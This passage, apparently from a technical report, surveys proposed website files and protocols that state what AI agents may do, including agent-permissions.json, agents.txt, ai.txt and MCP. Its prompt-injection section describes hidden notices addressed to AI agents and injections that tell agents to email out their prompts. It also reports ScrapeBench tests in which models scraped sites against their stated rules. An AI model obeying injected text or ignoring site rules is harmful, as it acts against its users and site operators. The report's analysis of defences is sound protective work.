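The first publishers of llms.txt were software companies, including AI companies, that sensibly wanted coding agents to use their current documentation. Chen recounts that Anthropic asked Mintlify to add the file to Anthropic's own documentation. OpenAI and Google's Gemini team publish one too. PPC Land notes that OpenAI and Anthropic direct site owners to robots.txt for managing crawlers, and mention llms.txt only in connection with developer documentation. But other site owners could easily take the AI companies' own files as a sign that these companies also read everyone else's.

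Linehan, whose own company is in the SEO trade, writes that the trade then began to promote llms.txt as a way to appear in AI answers, speculating that AI platforms would reward it. No major platform had promised to do so. Qian and colleagues cite a study of nearly 300,000 domains by the SEO company SE Ranking, which found no sign that sites with the file earned more citations. By then, products on sale included generators, validators, and audits that mark a site down for not having the file.

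Plugins and website builders had the largest effect on the number of files. Complete SEO, a WordPress plugin that its developer originally wrote for internal use and for clients, now has more than 20,000 active installations. Yoast, a much better-known SEO plugin, added automatic generation, and the website builder Wix creates a file for every site it hosts. Common Crawl attributes 68.27% of the files it collected to templates of this kind, and Wix alone produced 41%. Another 15,000 or so came from GoDaddy's template for parked domains, which are registered addresses with no real website. Many owners therefore never decided to publish an llms.txt file, and some probably do not know they have one.

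Platforms can generate the file with almost no effort. Redocly considers llms.txt overhyped but still creates it for customers, reasoning that it is free, does no harm and has a few real readers. The number of files is therefore a poor measure of support for the format. Unlike robots.txt, llms.txt could spread through a few software vendors without any AI company's involvement.

The same power could help sites like the theatre. Wix's template includes a line that directs agents to a Model Context Protocol interface, so more than 200,000 sites now advertise one, much as the theatre wants to. Wix could just as easily add a line refusing AI training, but no major AI company has committed to looking for it there.

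## agent-permissions.json: a list of permitted actions

A proposed file called agent-permissions.json can let an agent choose seats but require a person's approval before it pays, which neither robots.txt nor llms.txt can do. Marro and colleagues introduced it in December 2025 as an alternative to blocking all automated visitors. The Lightweight Agent Standards Working Group's specification, *agent-permissions.json*, is still a work in progress. Compliance is voluntary, but an agent that claims to honour the format must stay within the permissions in the file.

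### What the file contains

The file is a manifest, a structured statement of a site's rules. It uses JSON, a common format that stores data in named fields. An agent first looks for a link to the manifest in a page's HTML. If there is no link, the agent tries /.well-known/agent-permissions.json.

Marro and colleagues describe four top-level fields:

- `metadata` gives the version of the format and the date of the last change.
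- `resource_rules` contains rules about particular parts of a page, such as a button or a form.
- `action_guidelines` contains rules in ordinary language about broader behaviour.
- `api` lists interfaces that agents can use instead of the web pages.

The specification has a fifth field, `strict`, for actions that no rule covers. If its value is true, an agent must not take those actions, and if it is false, the agent may.

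Each resource rule combines a verb, a selector and a value that allows or forbids the action. The verb is one of a fixed list of 16, including read_content, click_element, submit_form and "all", which covers every kind of action. The selector identifies parts of the page using CSS, the language for styling web pages. For example, "#pay" matches the element with the ID "pay", and "*" matches everything. A rule can also have modifiers that limit how often an agent acts, how many actions it takes at once and what hours it can act, or that require a person to confirm.

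Action guidelines cover behaviour that no single button represents. Each has a directive (MUST, MUST NOT, SHOULD or SHOULD NOT), a description and, if needed, an exception. One of the group's examples forbids unsolicited messages to a site's users but makes an exception for its administrators.

The theatre's manifest could look like this:

```
{
  "metadata": {
    "schema_version": "1.0.0",
    "last_updated": "2026-12-01T09:00:00Z"
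  },
  "strict": false,
  "resource_rules": [
    { "verb": "click_element", "selector": "#find-seats", "allowed": true,
      "modifiers": { "rate_limit": { "max_requests": 10, "window_seconds": 60 } } },
    { "verb": "click_element", "selector": "#pay", "allowed": true,
      "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true } },
    { "verb": "submit_form", "selector": "#checkout", "allowed": true,
      "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true } },
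    { "verb": "execute_script", "selector": "*", "allowed": false }
  ],
  "action_guidelines": [
    { "directive": "MUST",
      "description": "Use the ticket interface to look up and book seats.",
      "exceptions": "MAY use the web pages for anything the interface lacks." },
    { "directive": "MUST NOT",
      "description": "Pay before the user has confirmed the seats and total price." }
  ],
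  "api": [
    { "type": "openapi",
      "endpoint": "https://theatre.example/api",
      "description": "Seat look-up and booking" }
  ]
}
```

Three of the four resource rules concern payment, because an agent could click the Pay button, submit the form without clicking it, or run a script that does either. The manifest leaves out the theatre's rules on search indexing and AI training. Indexing belongs in robots.txt, and the specification refers operators to AIPREF for preferences about the use of content.

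### A ticket purchase, step by step

Suppose a customer asks an agent to book two seats for Saturday and pay with a gift voucher, which the ticket interface does not accept.

1. The agent opens the listings page. The software around the model finds the manifest, checks that it is valid and keeps a copy.
2. The software adds the two guidelines and the address of the ticket interface to the model's prompt.
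3. The model discovers that the interface cannot take vouchers. It decides that the exception applies and continues on the web pages.
4. The model chooses to click "Find seats". Before passing the click to the browser, the software finds the matching rule and counts the clicks in the last minute. An eleventh click would have to wait.
5. The model types in the customer's name and voucher code. No rule covers this, and `strict` is false, so the software lets it continue.
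6. The model chooses to click "Pay". The software finds that the rule allows the click only with human confirmation, so it shows the customer the seats and the price. When she agrees, it passes the click to the browser.

Developers can use the *Agent Permissions Python Library* from las-wg (the group's GitHub name) for the checks in steps 4 and 6. They give it the manifest, the verb and the page element, and it returns whether the manifest allows the action and on what conditions. Developers still have to write the code that asks the customer.

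Without the voucher, the agent would have used the ticket interface, which has no Pay button, so the resource rule that requires confirmation would not apply. The limit of ten look-ups a minute would not apply either, because entries in the `api` field cannot carry modifiers. Only the guideline would guard against an unapproved payment. Marro and colleagues consider an API nearly always preferable to clicking through pages, so the manifest's firmest rules cover the route they least want agents to take. The theatre would have to build the limit and the confirmation into the interface.

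### What code can check

Ordinary code can enforce the resource rules because it sits between the model and the browser. It can block a forbidden click even if the model has misread the page or been misled by an attacker. The guidelines, however, depend on the model's judgement.

| The theatre's rule | Where the manifest states it | What applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten seat look-ups a minute, on the web pages | Resource rule | Code |
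| A person confirms payment, on the web pages | Resource rules | Code, then the customer |
| A person confirms payment, through the ticket interface | Guideline | Model |
| Agents use the ticket interface | Guideline and API entry | Model |

A model might reasonably treat the customer's request, "Get me two seats for under £80", as confirmation of the total price, whereas the code would still stop and ask her to confirm. Under the specification, developers should log violations of guidelines, recording a broken MUST NOT as an error and a broken SHOULD NOT as a warning. But the agent's software keeps this log, and the theatre never sees it.

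The theatre's original rule did not specify whose requests count towards the limit. The specification applies a rate limit to each "agent instance", so many customers' agents could together far exceed ten look-ups a minute. The specification does not define an instance, so an agent that splits its work among five copies could arguably make 50 look-ups a minute.

Resource rules can also fail without anyone noticing. If a designer renames the Pay button "buy-now", the rule for "#pay" no longer matches it, and because `strict` is false, an agent may click the button without asking. Setting `strict` to true would prevent this, but the theatre would then have to list everything agents are allowed to do. Marro and colleagues offer a tool that crawls a site and writes selectors based on plain-language policies, such as "don't let agents register an account". An operator could run it after every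 redesign.

The order of precedence can also surprise operators. A rule for a specific verb overrides a rule for "all", and rules for the same verb follow the priority rules of CSS, in which a more specific selector takes precedence. If the theatre forbids "all" on its staff menu but allows "click_element" everywhere, agents are allowed to click on the staff menu, because the rule for the specific verb takes precedence even though its selector is broader.

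An agent should treat an invalid manifest as if it did not exist and fall back on its own safety policies. A missing comma could therefore lead an agent to ignore the theatre's confirmation rule. The specification also contradicts itself about verbs added in future versions. Its text requires agents to treat an unknown verb as forbidden, but its formal schema makes any file with an unknown verb invalid. If the group added a seventeenth verb, an agent with the old schema would discard every rule in any file that used the new verb.

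### Admitting the agents that comply

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) calls the result of blanket blocking an arms race. Sites add defences against bots, developers find ways around them, and sites respond with stricter defences or lawsuits. Marro and colleagues hope a published list of rules would let site operators judge visitors by whether they follow the rules rather than whether they are automated. Sites could then admit compliant agents and block only the others.

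Many sites turn away agents that identify themselves. For *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues sent two openly automated programs to the home pages of 555 sites belonging to clients of two payment processors. Neither program could read the page at 105 of them (18.9%). The share was 43% for the 35 travel sites and 29% for retail sites, but 8% for sports and venue sites, the group most like the theatre. Some sites that refused these research programs may admit better-known agents.

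The same researchers examined four large merchants more closely and found that three blocked the declared programs from their offer pages. When they tested those three again with an AI assistant operating a customer's ordinary browser, with the customer present, the assistant could read the pages at all of them. A developer could reasonably conclude that identifying an agent honestly gets it blocked.

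Many agents already look like ordinary browsers, and *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how to detect browsing agents, notes that some never identify themselves. This is a serious problem for the central argument, because an agent that passes for a person already gets in, so it gains nothing by following the manifest and risks little by ignoring it. The specification also gives an agent no way to tell a site that it follows the file. Signed requests, which a later section covers, could at least show which company is responsible for an agent.

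Even with a known agent, the theatre could detect only some breaches. It could record clicks with a script on its pages, but it could not tell from those records or the server log whether an agent had copied text or had a person's approval to pay. The theatre could also set a trap by adding an invisible link and forbidding agents to follow it. Anything that follows the link is probably automated and has either ignored the manifest or never read it. *FP-Agent* lists such honeypots among the methods that commercial bot detectors already use.

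Marro and colleagues accept that malicious agents will ignore the file, but argue that it still gives a site's defences, whatever they are, a definite standard to apply. That is useful, but it supports a narrower version of their argument, because a site can reward compliance only among agents it can identify and only with rules whose violation it can detect.

### Why a developer would comply

Marro and colleagues argue that agent developers would comply mainly to avoid blocks, rate limits and CAPTCHAs. Developers could also advertise a "compliant mode" to customers, and one permission check could replace the special handling they now write for individual sites. These benefits depend on sites treating compliant agents better, and sites have little reason to do that until agents comply.

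Their argument about defaults is more convincing. If popular browser-control software checked manifests automatically, a developer would have to switch the check off to ignore the rules, and many small developers would never bother. Most of the fetchers behind the apps in ChatGPT's store never requested robots.txt, which suggests that developers tend to keep the default.

Large companies have considered such rules and made different choices. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) tested AI search services between September and November 2026 on websites the researchers controlled. Anthropic's fetcher read robots.txt before it requested pages. OpenAI's never requested the file, and the researchers saw no request for it that they could attribute to xAI's, which presented itself as an ordinary browser. The robots.txt on the test sites allowed everything, so the study doesn't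 show whether the fetchers would obey a refusal.

Chen and colleagues also found that no service waited when a server sent Retry-After, a standard signal to come back later. These services fetch and read pages rather than buy tickets, but the result is a bad sign for the theatre's limit of ten look-ups a minute. Companies that ignore a delay the server requests directly may not look for one in a separate file.

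*terms.txt* (2026), a rival proposal that links access to consent and payment, dismisses robots.txt's successors as "declarations with nothing behind them". The description also fits agent-permissions.json, though the proposal does not list it. The lack of backing may matter less for the theatre's confirmation rule, which many developers would want anyway, since an agent that buys the wrong seats leaves them with an angry customer.

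### Keeping out rivals

A site could also use a manifest to protect itself from competition. Rules have no field for an agent's name, so it is hard to single out one company's agent. This makes the format less flexible than robots.txt, and probably fairer. But an operator could still write a guideline against a purpose, such as "MUST NOT collect prices for comparison with other sellers", or serve different manifests to different visitors.

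The specification does not prevent this. Because the file is advisory, a comparison service could ignore an unfair rule, but it could then no longer claim to honour the format, and the site could cite the breach as grounds for blocking it.

Pattison and colleagues, including Tiziano Piccardi, who also co-wrote the manifest paper, argue that users should normally be able to delegate whatever they may do themselves. They say a site should restrict agents only to address a concrete risk, and that the restriction should be the least restrictive one available and do no more harm than good. They accept server load, fraud and other people's privacy as legitimate reasons. They reject protecting a competitive position as a reason, and doubt that protecting advertising revenue is legitimate, since users may already block adverts.

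Pattison and colleagues also want sites to disclose what they forbid and why. The manifest could list the restrictions, but it has no field for reasons. Adding one would be easy and would make a weak excuse more visible, but it would not make the excuse unlawful. They acknowledge that US antitrust law offers little help, because the Supreme Court affirmed in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that companies generally have no duty to aid competitors. They see more promise in consumer protection law, under which the Federal Trade Commission could treat secret blocking as deceptive if a platform had led its customers to expect access. This would not help against a site that openly publishes an anti-competitive rule.

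### When a rule looks like an attack

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone places text where an AI model will read it, to make the model obey the attacker instead of its user or developer. A fake review on the theatre's website might contain instructions to send customers' details elsewhere. Developers therefore train agents to distrust instructions on web pages. The theatre's guidelines are also instructions from a website, so an agent with good defences may disregard them.

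Cloudflare's developer documentation contains a harmless example. Every HTML page has a hidden notice that begins "STOP! If you are an AI agent or LLM, read this before continuing." Jesus and Morrison explain that Cloudflare uses it to send agents to a Markdown copy of the page, which takes up less of a model's context. Cloudflare removes the notice from the Markdown copies so that agents don't keep looking for a version they already have.

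The advice saves agents time and money. But the notice is invisible to people, addresses AI models directly, interrupts their task and sends them to a different address, much as an attacker's text might. A note in Pydantic's *Playwright Browser* documentation looks even more suspicious, because someone trying to spy on users could write almost the same one. Pydantic, a Python software company, asks agents to add a description of their goal and the name of the model they run on to the address of every page they fetch. It says this helps its staff fix pages where agents get stuck, and it warns agents not to include confidential information.

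*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) collected injections from real web pages. Some order AI visitors to stop what they are doing, while others direct them to request a particular address with extra parameters or to email out their prompts. An agent cannot distinguish these from well-meant notices by wording alone.

### How models treat a site's rules

The best evidence on how models respond to site rules concerns scraping, the automated copying of web content. *ScrapeBench* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) told six models to scrape the home pages of popular websites, 1,626 of which prohibited scraping in their terms of service, their robots.txt or both. It counted a model as compliant if the model fetched no content from such a site.

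With no mention of rules, five of the six models complied almost never and Grok complied 11% of the time. The researchers then varied the prompt:

| Model | Prompt linked to the rules | Prompt contained the rules and a legal warning | Prompt told the model to ignore the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.5% | 85.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.6% | 85.7% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.2% | 60.6% | 11.7% |
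| Grok 4.2 | 7.9% | 59.7% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 Max | 7.6% | 13.8% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.7% | 62.7% | 9.5% |

Claude refused to scrape 99.7% of the sites that prohibited scraping, but given the same prompt, it also refused 98.5% of the sites that did not, so it was probably reacting to the user's wording and not to the sites' rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since these tests.

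GPT-5.2 often broke sites' rules even after reading them. When the prompt contained links, it fetched robots.txt every time and the terms of service 82.8% of the time, but it complied in only 14.2% of cases. At 1,024 of the 1,626 sites, only the terms prohibited scraping. In the sampled violations where a model gave a reason, 69.7% of the reasons were that robots.txt contained no ban, and the model then disregarded the terms. In these violations, the model wrongly gave precedence to the more permissive document, which need not mean that it distrusted the site.

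Models complied much more often when the rules were already in the prompt, which is where the working group wants developers to put a manifest's guidelines. The comparison is imperfect because the user had supplied the text in the experiment, which gave it some authority. Imperial and colleagues also warn that most models stopped checking the original rules once the prompt contained them, so an attacker could insert false ones. They suggest that developers might include site rules and an order to comply in their own standing instructions to the model. For a manifest, the software would also have to fetch the file directly from the site.

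### Making written rules safer

Marro and colleagues recognise that a malicious site could use guidelines for prompt injection. They advise developers to treat the manifest as untrusted input, keep its rules separate from the user's task and limit which parts can influence critical actions. They think the file adds no fundamentally new risk, since agents already read untrusted text from the same sites. This is fair, but developers still have to decide how much weight a model should give to a "MUST" from an untrusted source.

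A fixed location helps establish who wrote a rule. Anyone might be able to post a review on the theatre's site, but normally only the operator can put a file under /.well-known/. The current specification weakens this protection by letting a page link to a manifest at another address, which need not belong to the same site. A fixed location also does not protect against a dishonest operator.

A limited vocabulary gives stronger protection. Code can apply the rule about the Pay button without showing the model any text from the site, and none of the 16 verbs could make an agent email somebody. But many reasonable rules have no verb. For example, the theatre could forbid agents to hold seats that nobody has asked for only in a guideline. The `api` field also needs care, because it can direct an agent to send a customer's details to any address.

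Developers could also accept only rules that restrict an agent. If a site forbids payment without confirmation, obeying delays the user by a few seconds, even if the site is malicious. A rule that requires the agent to do something new is much riskier. The specification partly follows this approach, because an invalid file cannot give an agent extra permissions, but MUST and SHOULD guidelines can still require actions. One of the group's examples recommends that agents add "_bot" to the username when they register an account. Under a restrict-only policy, the theatre would have to reword its rule about the ticket interface as a ban on booking through the web pages when the interface can make the booking.

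Restrictions can still harm users. A ticket seller could forbid agents from reading the part of the page that shows the booking fee, or from visiting other sellers. An agent should therefore apply a site's rules only on that site, and tell the user if a rule has stopped it from reading something that affects the purchase.

The safest version of the proposal would keep only the resource rules, put them at a fixed location, and not allow them to require new actions. This would be enough to require a person's approval at the theatre's web checkout. It would lose the flexible guidelines that Marro and colleagues consider well suited to language models, but an agent has the most reason to distrust those guidelines.

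### Adoption

Nobody appears to have adopted agent-permissions.json in the year since its publication, and no published test has measured whether agents follow it. By March 2026, the specification's public repository contained nine sets of changes and no official release. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues mention permission manifests only as a proposal. Jesus and Morrison describe a Cloudflare tool that scores sites on their readiness for agents, but the standards they list do not include agent-permissions.json.

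Others have started work on the same problem separately. On 22 March 2026, Wolfgang Wimmer proposed a group to write machine-readable policies for what agents may do, hosted by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops many of the web's standards. The announcement, W3C's *Agent-to-Web Framework (A2WF) Community Group* (2026), describes agents filling in forms, making bookings and placing orders, and argues that operators "currently have no machine-readable way to govern these actions". It mentions robots.txt and AIPREF but not agent-permissions.json. Anyone can propose such a group, and W3C does not endorse a group's work by hosting it.

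## agents.txt, ai.txt and other files that compete for the same job

In June 2026, two proposals used the same address, /.well-known/agents.txt, for different purposes. *AGENTS.TXT*, an Internet-Draft (Cardillo, 2026), uses the file to list what agents can do on a site. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) uses it to set terms of access for different classes of agent. A site can publish only one file at an address, so the theatre would have to choose one proposal and hope that visiting agents followed the same one.

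### Two files at one address

Cardillo argues that sites routinely block agents because they have no standard way to offer them an approved route. In Cardillo's format, the theatre could write:

```
Spec-Version: 1.0
Site-Name: Riverside Theatre
Site-URL: https://theatre.example

Capability: seat-search
  Endpoint: https://theatre.example/api/seats
  Protocol: REST
  Rate-Limit: 10/minute

Disallow: /book/*

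Agent: *
```

The Capability block describes one action and where to send the request. Because the Disallow line bars agents from the web booking pages, adding a second block for buying tickets would nearly express the theatre's fifth rule, that agents use the ticket interface. The file can also state the limit of ten look-ups a minute, but this is only advisory, and Cardillo requires servers to enforce their own limits. The format has no field for requiring a person to confirm a payment.

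Bandara and colleagues start from the principle that an agent should have the same access as the person it represents. Their file groups agents by purpose:

```
[personal-agent]
allow: true
rate-limit: 100000 tokens/day
auth-required: false

[training-crawler]
allow: false
```

Tokens are the pieces of text that language models process, so this limit applies to how much an agent reads rather than how often it sends requests.

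Suppose the theatre publishes the second file and a program written for Cardillo's format reads it. The program skips "[personal-agent]", which has no colon, and reaches "allow: true". In Cardillo's format, a path follows the word "Allow", and the draft does not specify whether capitals matter in field names. A program that ignores capitals would read "true" and "false" as paths. No page matches either path, and under the robots.txt conventions that Cardillo borrows, a page that matches no rule is open. The program would therefore treat the whole site as open, even to a training crawler.

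A case-sensitive program would skip both lines as unknown fields and find no access rules. In that case, Cardillo's draft permits only the paths mentioned in the file's capabilities. This file has none, so the program would treat the whole site as closed. A stricter program would reject the file because it lacks required fields such as Site-Name, but the draft does not explain what an agent should do next.

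A program written for Bandara and colleagues' format could make the reverse mistake. It would search the first file for a heading in square brackets and find none. Bandara and colleagues do not specify what an agent should do when its class is missing, so the program might act as if the theatre had no policy and open the booking pages that the Disallow line forbids.

Bandara and colleagues propose that each request carry a header called Agent-Intent, which states the agent's purpose, and that the server automatically apply the policy for that purpose. They write that their file, unlike robots.txt, "is not an honor system", but the server would still rely on the agent to describe its purpose honestly. A training crawler could declare "personal-use". They also want agents to sign the header that identifies them, which would show who sent a request but not why. Their example includes a class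 called "malicious-bot", but none of the five purposes an agent can declare corresponds to it.

### A third agents.txt

Dutta (2025) had already used the name for *AGENTS.TXT*, a draft that expired in April 2026. Dutta's file goes at /agents.txt, where Cardillo's agents look if they find nothing under /.well-known/. It lists paths in lines such as "/dashboard ALLOW limit=50", a syntax that neither of the newer formats supports.

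Dutta's file must begin with a hash, a fingerprint computed from the rules that follow. If the hash is missing or wrong, an agent must treat the entire site as closed. An agent that followed Dutta's draft and found Cardillo's file at /agents.txt would leave. Dutta chose this strict approach to prevent accidental exposure, whereas agents ignore an invalid agent-permissions.json. Either choice is defensible for a damaged file, but Dutta's also shuts out agents when the file is valid in another format. The draft's own example has the wrong hash, that of an empty file, above three rules, though Dutta warns that the sample "may not be accurate".

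In *agent-manifest.txt*, van Veen explains that he renamed his own agents.txt in March 2026 because Dutta and several community projects were using the name for different purposes. Three months later, Cardillo adopted the name agents.txt, as did Bandara's team. Cardillo's draft discusses Dutta's and explains how the two differ, but keeps the name.

### Several versions of ai.txt

The name ai.txt has at least three meanings. In 2023, the company Spawning introduced a file at /ai.txt that lets sites opt out of text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of content. Li and others used the name for an academic proposal in 2025. *AI.TXT* (Cardillo, 2026), a companion to the agents.txt draft, proposes a file at /.well-known/ai.txt with fields for training, scraping, indexing and caching. This file can also state licence terms and whether AI outputs must credit the site.

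Cardillo describes this file as a successor to Spawning's and a "strict superset" of it, which is fair in terms of the subjects it covers. But Cardillo tells agents to look only under /.well-known/, so an agent following the draft would miss an opt-out published in Spawning's format, which uses a different address. The separate locations at least prevent the agent from misreading one file as the other.

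Cardillo intends agents.txt to cover what agents *can* do and ai.txt to cover what they *may* do, but the two overlap. Both can set a rate limit for a named agent, and both can restrict reading, with "Disallow" in agents.txt and "Scraping: deny" in ai.txt. If the theatre set a limit of ten requests a minute in agents.txt and sixty in ai.txt, neither draft specifies which limit would apply.

Cardillo's draft gives usage preferences in ai.txt the same authority as those in robots.txt or in a server's response headers. It treats conflicts between them as out of scope and suggests that AIPREF may resolve them. If each version of ai.txt counts separately, the theatre could now put its ban on training in six places instead of four.

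### At least fifteen drafts

Four other Internet-Drafts from mid-2026 propose files for websites to publish. *The AI Discovery Endpoint* (Choi, 2026) describes a file that lists a service's actions and how agents should log in. *AgentManifest* (Jernalczyk, 2026) adds a risk level to each capability and has a section on consent, which brings it closer than Cardillo's drafts to the theatre's rule about payment. *AI Manifest* (Han, 2026) proposes that sites warn agents about confusing parts of their pages and suggest shortcuts. *ai-safety.txt* (Fane, 2026) proposes that a site declare its safety posture before an agent reads anything else there.

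| Draft | File or address | Version dated | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutta | /agents.txt | 7 October 2025 | 10 April 2026 |
| Han | A JSON manifest | 2 June 2026 | 4 December 2026 |
| Cardillo | /.well-known/agents.txt | 12 June 2026 | 14 December 2026 |
| Cardillo | /.well-known/ai.txt | 12 June 2026 | 14 December 2026 |
| Jernalczyk | /.well-known/agent.json | July 2026 | 7 January 2027 |
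| Fane | ai-safety.txt | July 2026 | 7 January 2027 |
| Choi | /.well-known/ai | 28 July 2026 | 29 January 2027 |

All seven are individual submissions. An Internet-Draft lapses after six months unless its author posts a new version, so several could disappear this winter.

A second group of drafts concerns discovery, or how software finds an agent or service and learns how to reach it. *Discovery of Agents, Workloads, and Named entities* (Farrel, 2026), a request to form an IETF working group, lists eight drafts as potential solutions. With the seven files, that makes at least 15 drafts. The true number is probably higher, since neither list is complete. The count of 15 excludes most of the 12 entries in IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)*, which concern how agents exchange messages.

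Some differences between the discovery drafts are tiny. *A Survey of AI Agent Discovery Mechanisms* (Jimenez, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares four drafts that use the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates site names into network addresses. One puts its records under "_agents" and another under "_agent". A program that looked for "_agents" would miss a site that had published its records under "_agent".

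*The IETF has 11 competing agent discovery drafts* (Global Chat, 2026), a blog post from April, gives a lower count, but its details are unreliable. It gives the wrong surname and address for Dutta's draft, and it counts MCP Server Cards, which are not an Internet-Draft.

### Is anyone merging them?

No IETF or W3C group appears to have taken on merging these files. The nearest candidate is DAWN, the working group that Farrel's request led to. Its October charter, IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), calls for a common way to find an AI resource and obtain minimal public information about it, such as its type and the protocol it uses. The charter excludes everything after the initial discovery, as well as catalogues of capabilities, which make up most of Cardillo's agents.txt. It does not mention rules that a website sets for its visitors.

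The group's scope is narrow because people disagreed about almost everything broader. The IETF (2026) minutes of a July meeting in Vienna show participants arguing over whether discovery should work across the whole internet, whether it should use DNS and whether to deal with trust first. One asked for a mechanism covering how agents behave after discovery. Éric Vyncke, the IETF area director responsible for the proposal, warned repeatedly against trying to "boil the ocean". This is sensible advice for a new working group, but it leaves conduct rules such as the theatre's outside the group's work.

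A separate IETF effort on communication between agents ran into a similar disagreement over what problem to address. According to IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF*, participants voted 154 to 51 in a show of hands to form a working group, but 124 to 38 against its initial scope.

The A2WF group at W3C proposes one more file, siteai.json, in which a website operator can state permissions, restrictions and legal terms. The Semantic Agent Communication Community Group is drafting common meanings for messages between agents, but these would not define what a website allows.

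AIPREF comes closest to reconciling rival signals, since its charter covers conflicting expressions of preference. But it only addresses how content is used. It could eventually settle which training preference an agent should follow, but not whether agents.txt or ai.txt sets the limit on seat look-ups.

### A finished standard that few sites use

Even if one draft became the standard, sites might not adopt it. The API Catalog is already a published IETF standard, yet Cloudflare's scan of popular domains found almost no sites with one. Jesus and Morrison do not include agents.txt or ai.txt in their list of standards, so the scan has no figure for either.

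Content Signals were far more common. They were easier to adopt than a new file because operators only had to add a line to a file they already had, and Cloudflare offered to add it for them. Another feature, which lets agents request a Markdown copy of a page, worked on 3.9% of sites. Its advantage was that some agents already requested Markdown. In February 2026, Cloudflare tested seven agents and found that three, including Claude Code, did so by default. An operator who supported the feature could expect it to save those agents time, but the theatre has no such assurance about agents.txt.

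Cloudflare's scanning tool could change these numbers. For every check a site fails, the tool gives the owner a prompt for a coding agent, which then adds the missing feature. If Cloudflare included agents.txt in the score, thousands of owners might publish one within weeks. As with llms.txt, the number of files would then be weak evidence of whether agents read them.

### Why new files keep appearing

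Posting an Internet-Draft takes very little effort. The record for *Agent Identity and Discovery (AID)* (Nemethi, 2026) shows that Nemethi uploaded the draft and the IETF's system accepted and published it on the same day in March. Nobody has to check the contents first, so mistakes can get through. Dutta's draft, for example, cites the robots.txt standard under the wrong title and credits it to someone who did not write it.

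Getting other people to work on a draft is much harder than publishing one. Later in October 2025, Dutta (2025) asked the IETF's HTTP working group whether it might discuss or adopt his proposal, and offered to prepare slides. The draft expired without a second version. It is therefore easier to propose another file than to reduce the number of competing files, which takes the attention of busy people who have no particular reason to prefer one to another.

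Authors also have no duty to consult their rivals. At the Vienna meeting, one participant complained that many presentations included no related work. Cardillo does discuss related work at length, but mostly to explain why each existing file does a different job. This is a normal way to justify a proposal, but it may overstate the need for a separate file. An author who joined an existing effort would have to compromise on the design and share control. In Cardillo's drafts, the proposed entries for the registry of well-known addresses list Cardillo as the person in charge of future changes to both files.

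Competing formats probably keep appearing mainly because no major agent developer has promised to read any of the existing ones. Anyone who wanted to replace robots.txt would have to persuade search engines to read something else, and operators to rewrite files that already work. Someone who proposes a new version of agents.txt has no such audience to lose. If OpenAI, Anthropic or Google committed to one format, most of the others would lose their purpose, even if the chosen format were not the best.

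Groups sometimes reuse what exists. Jimenez and colleagues report that when the community behind A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, needed a way to list several agents on one site, it adopted the API Catalog instead of inventing another file. At the Vienna meeting, Ted Hardie similarly recommended finding out what people already publish and use successfully, then making it work across companies. This approach suits interfaces, which already have some use to build on. It helps less with conduct rules, because apart from robots.txt there is hardly any established practice to standardise.

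Eliot Lear, another participant, suggested that the group develop several approaches and decide what to standardise after some practical experience. Waiting does little harm where rival files have different addresses, and a developer can support more than one. Global Chat advises developers to support several formats and build a layer that translates between them. But that layer has to identify a file's format before translating it. An opening line naming the format would be enough to tell the versions of agents.txt apart. Cardillo's files open with a version number, "1.0", but the other versions could use the same number.

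## MCP, A2A and shopping protocols: rules built into an interface

A protocol is an agreed format and sequence of messages between two programs. An agent can ignore a rule it reads in a file, but a site's server that uses a protocol offers certain actions and refuses everything else. If the theatre's server has actions for finding seats and buying tickets but none for posting reviews, an agent cannot post a review through it, even if the agent's user wants it to. This restriction applies only inside the interface, so an agent that controls a browser can still click through the theatre's ordinary web pages.

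### Buying a ticket through MCP

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI models to outside tools, in November 2024. The current version dates from 28 July 2026. To use MCP, the theatre would run an MCP server, and the agent's software would send requests to that server through an MCP client.

Suppose a customer wants two seats for Saturday, and her agent already has the address of the theatre's server. The client asks which tools the server offers, and one of the definitions it receives might look like this:

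```
{
  "name": "hold_seats",
  "description": "Holds seats for ten minutes and returns a hold_id.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "performance": { "type": "string" },
      "seats": { "type": "array", "items": { "type": "string" }, "maxItems": 8 }
    },
    "required": ["performance", "seats"]
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": false, "destructiveHint": false }
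}
```

The input schema sets out what the agent must send: a performance and a list of at most eight seats. The annotations describe the tool's effects. The purchase could then go as follows:

1. The client sends a `tools/list` request. The server returns `find_seats`, `hold_seats` and `buy_tickets`, and the client passes their definitions to the model.
2. The model chooses `find_seats`, which needs no login, and picks two seats from the results.
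3. The client calls `hold_seats`. The server refuses with the code 401 (Unauthorized) and includes the name of the permission that the client lacks, `tickets:buy`.
4. The client opens the theatre's login page in the customer's browser. She logs in and approves the request, and the client receives an access token to send with its later requests.
5. The client repeats the call with the token. The server holds the seats and returns a `hold_id`.
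6. The client calls `buy_tickets` with the `hold_id`. Instead of completing the sale, the server returns the status `input_required` and the address of a payment page.
7. The client shows the customer which site the address belongs to and asks whether to open it. She agrees, checks the seats and price on the theatre's page, and enters her card details.
8. The client repeats the call. The server finds that she has paid and returns the tickets.

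The login uses OAuth, a widely used standard that lets a program act on someone's account with a token instead of the password. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a token works only with the server it was meant for, so the theatre's token would not work at a cinema. A token can also carry limited permissions. If the customer had approved only seat look-ups, the server would reject an attempted purchase with the code 403 (Forbidden) and list the extra permission required. All of this is optional, so a theatre could run an MCP server with no login.

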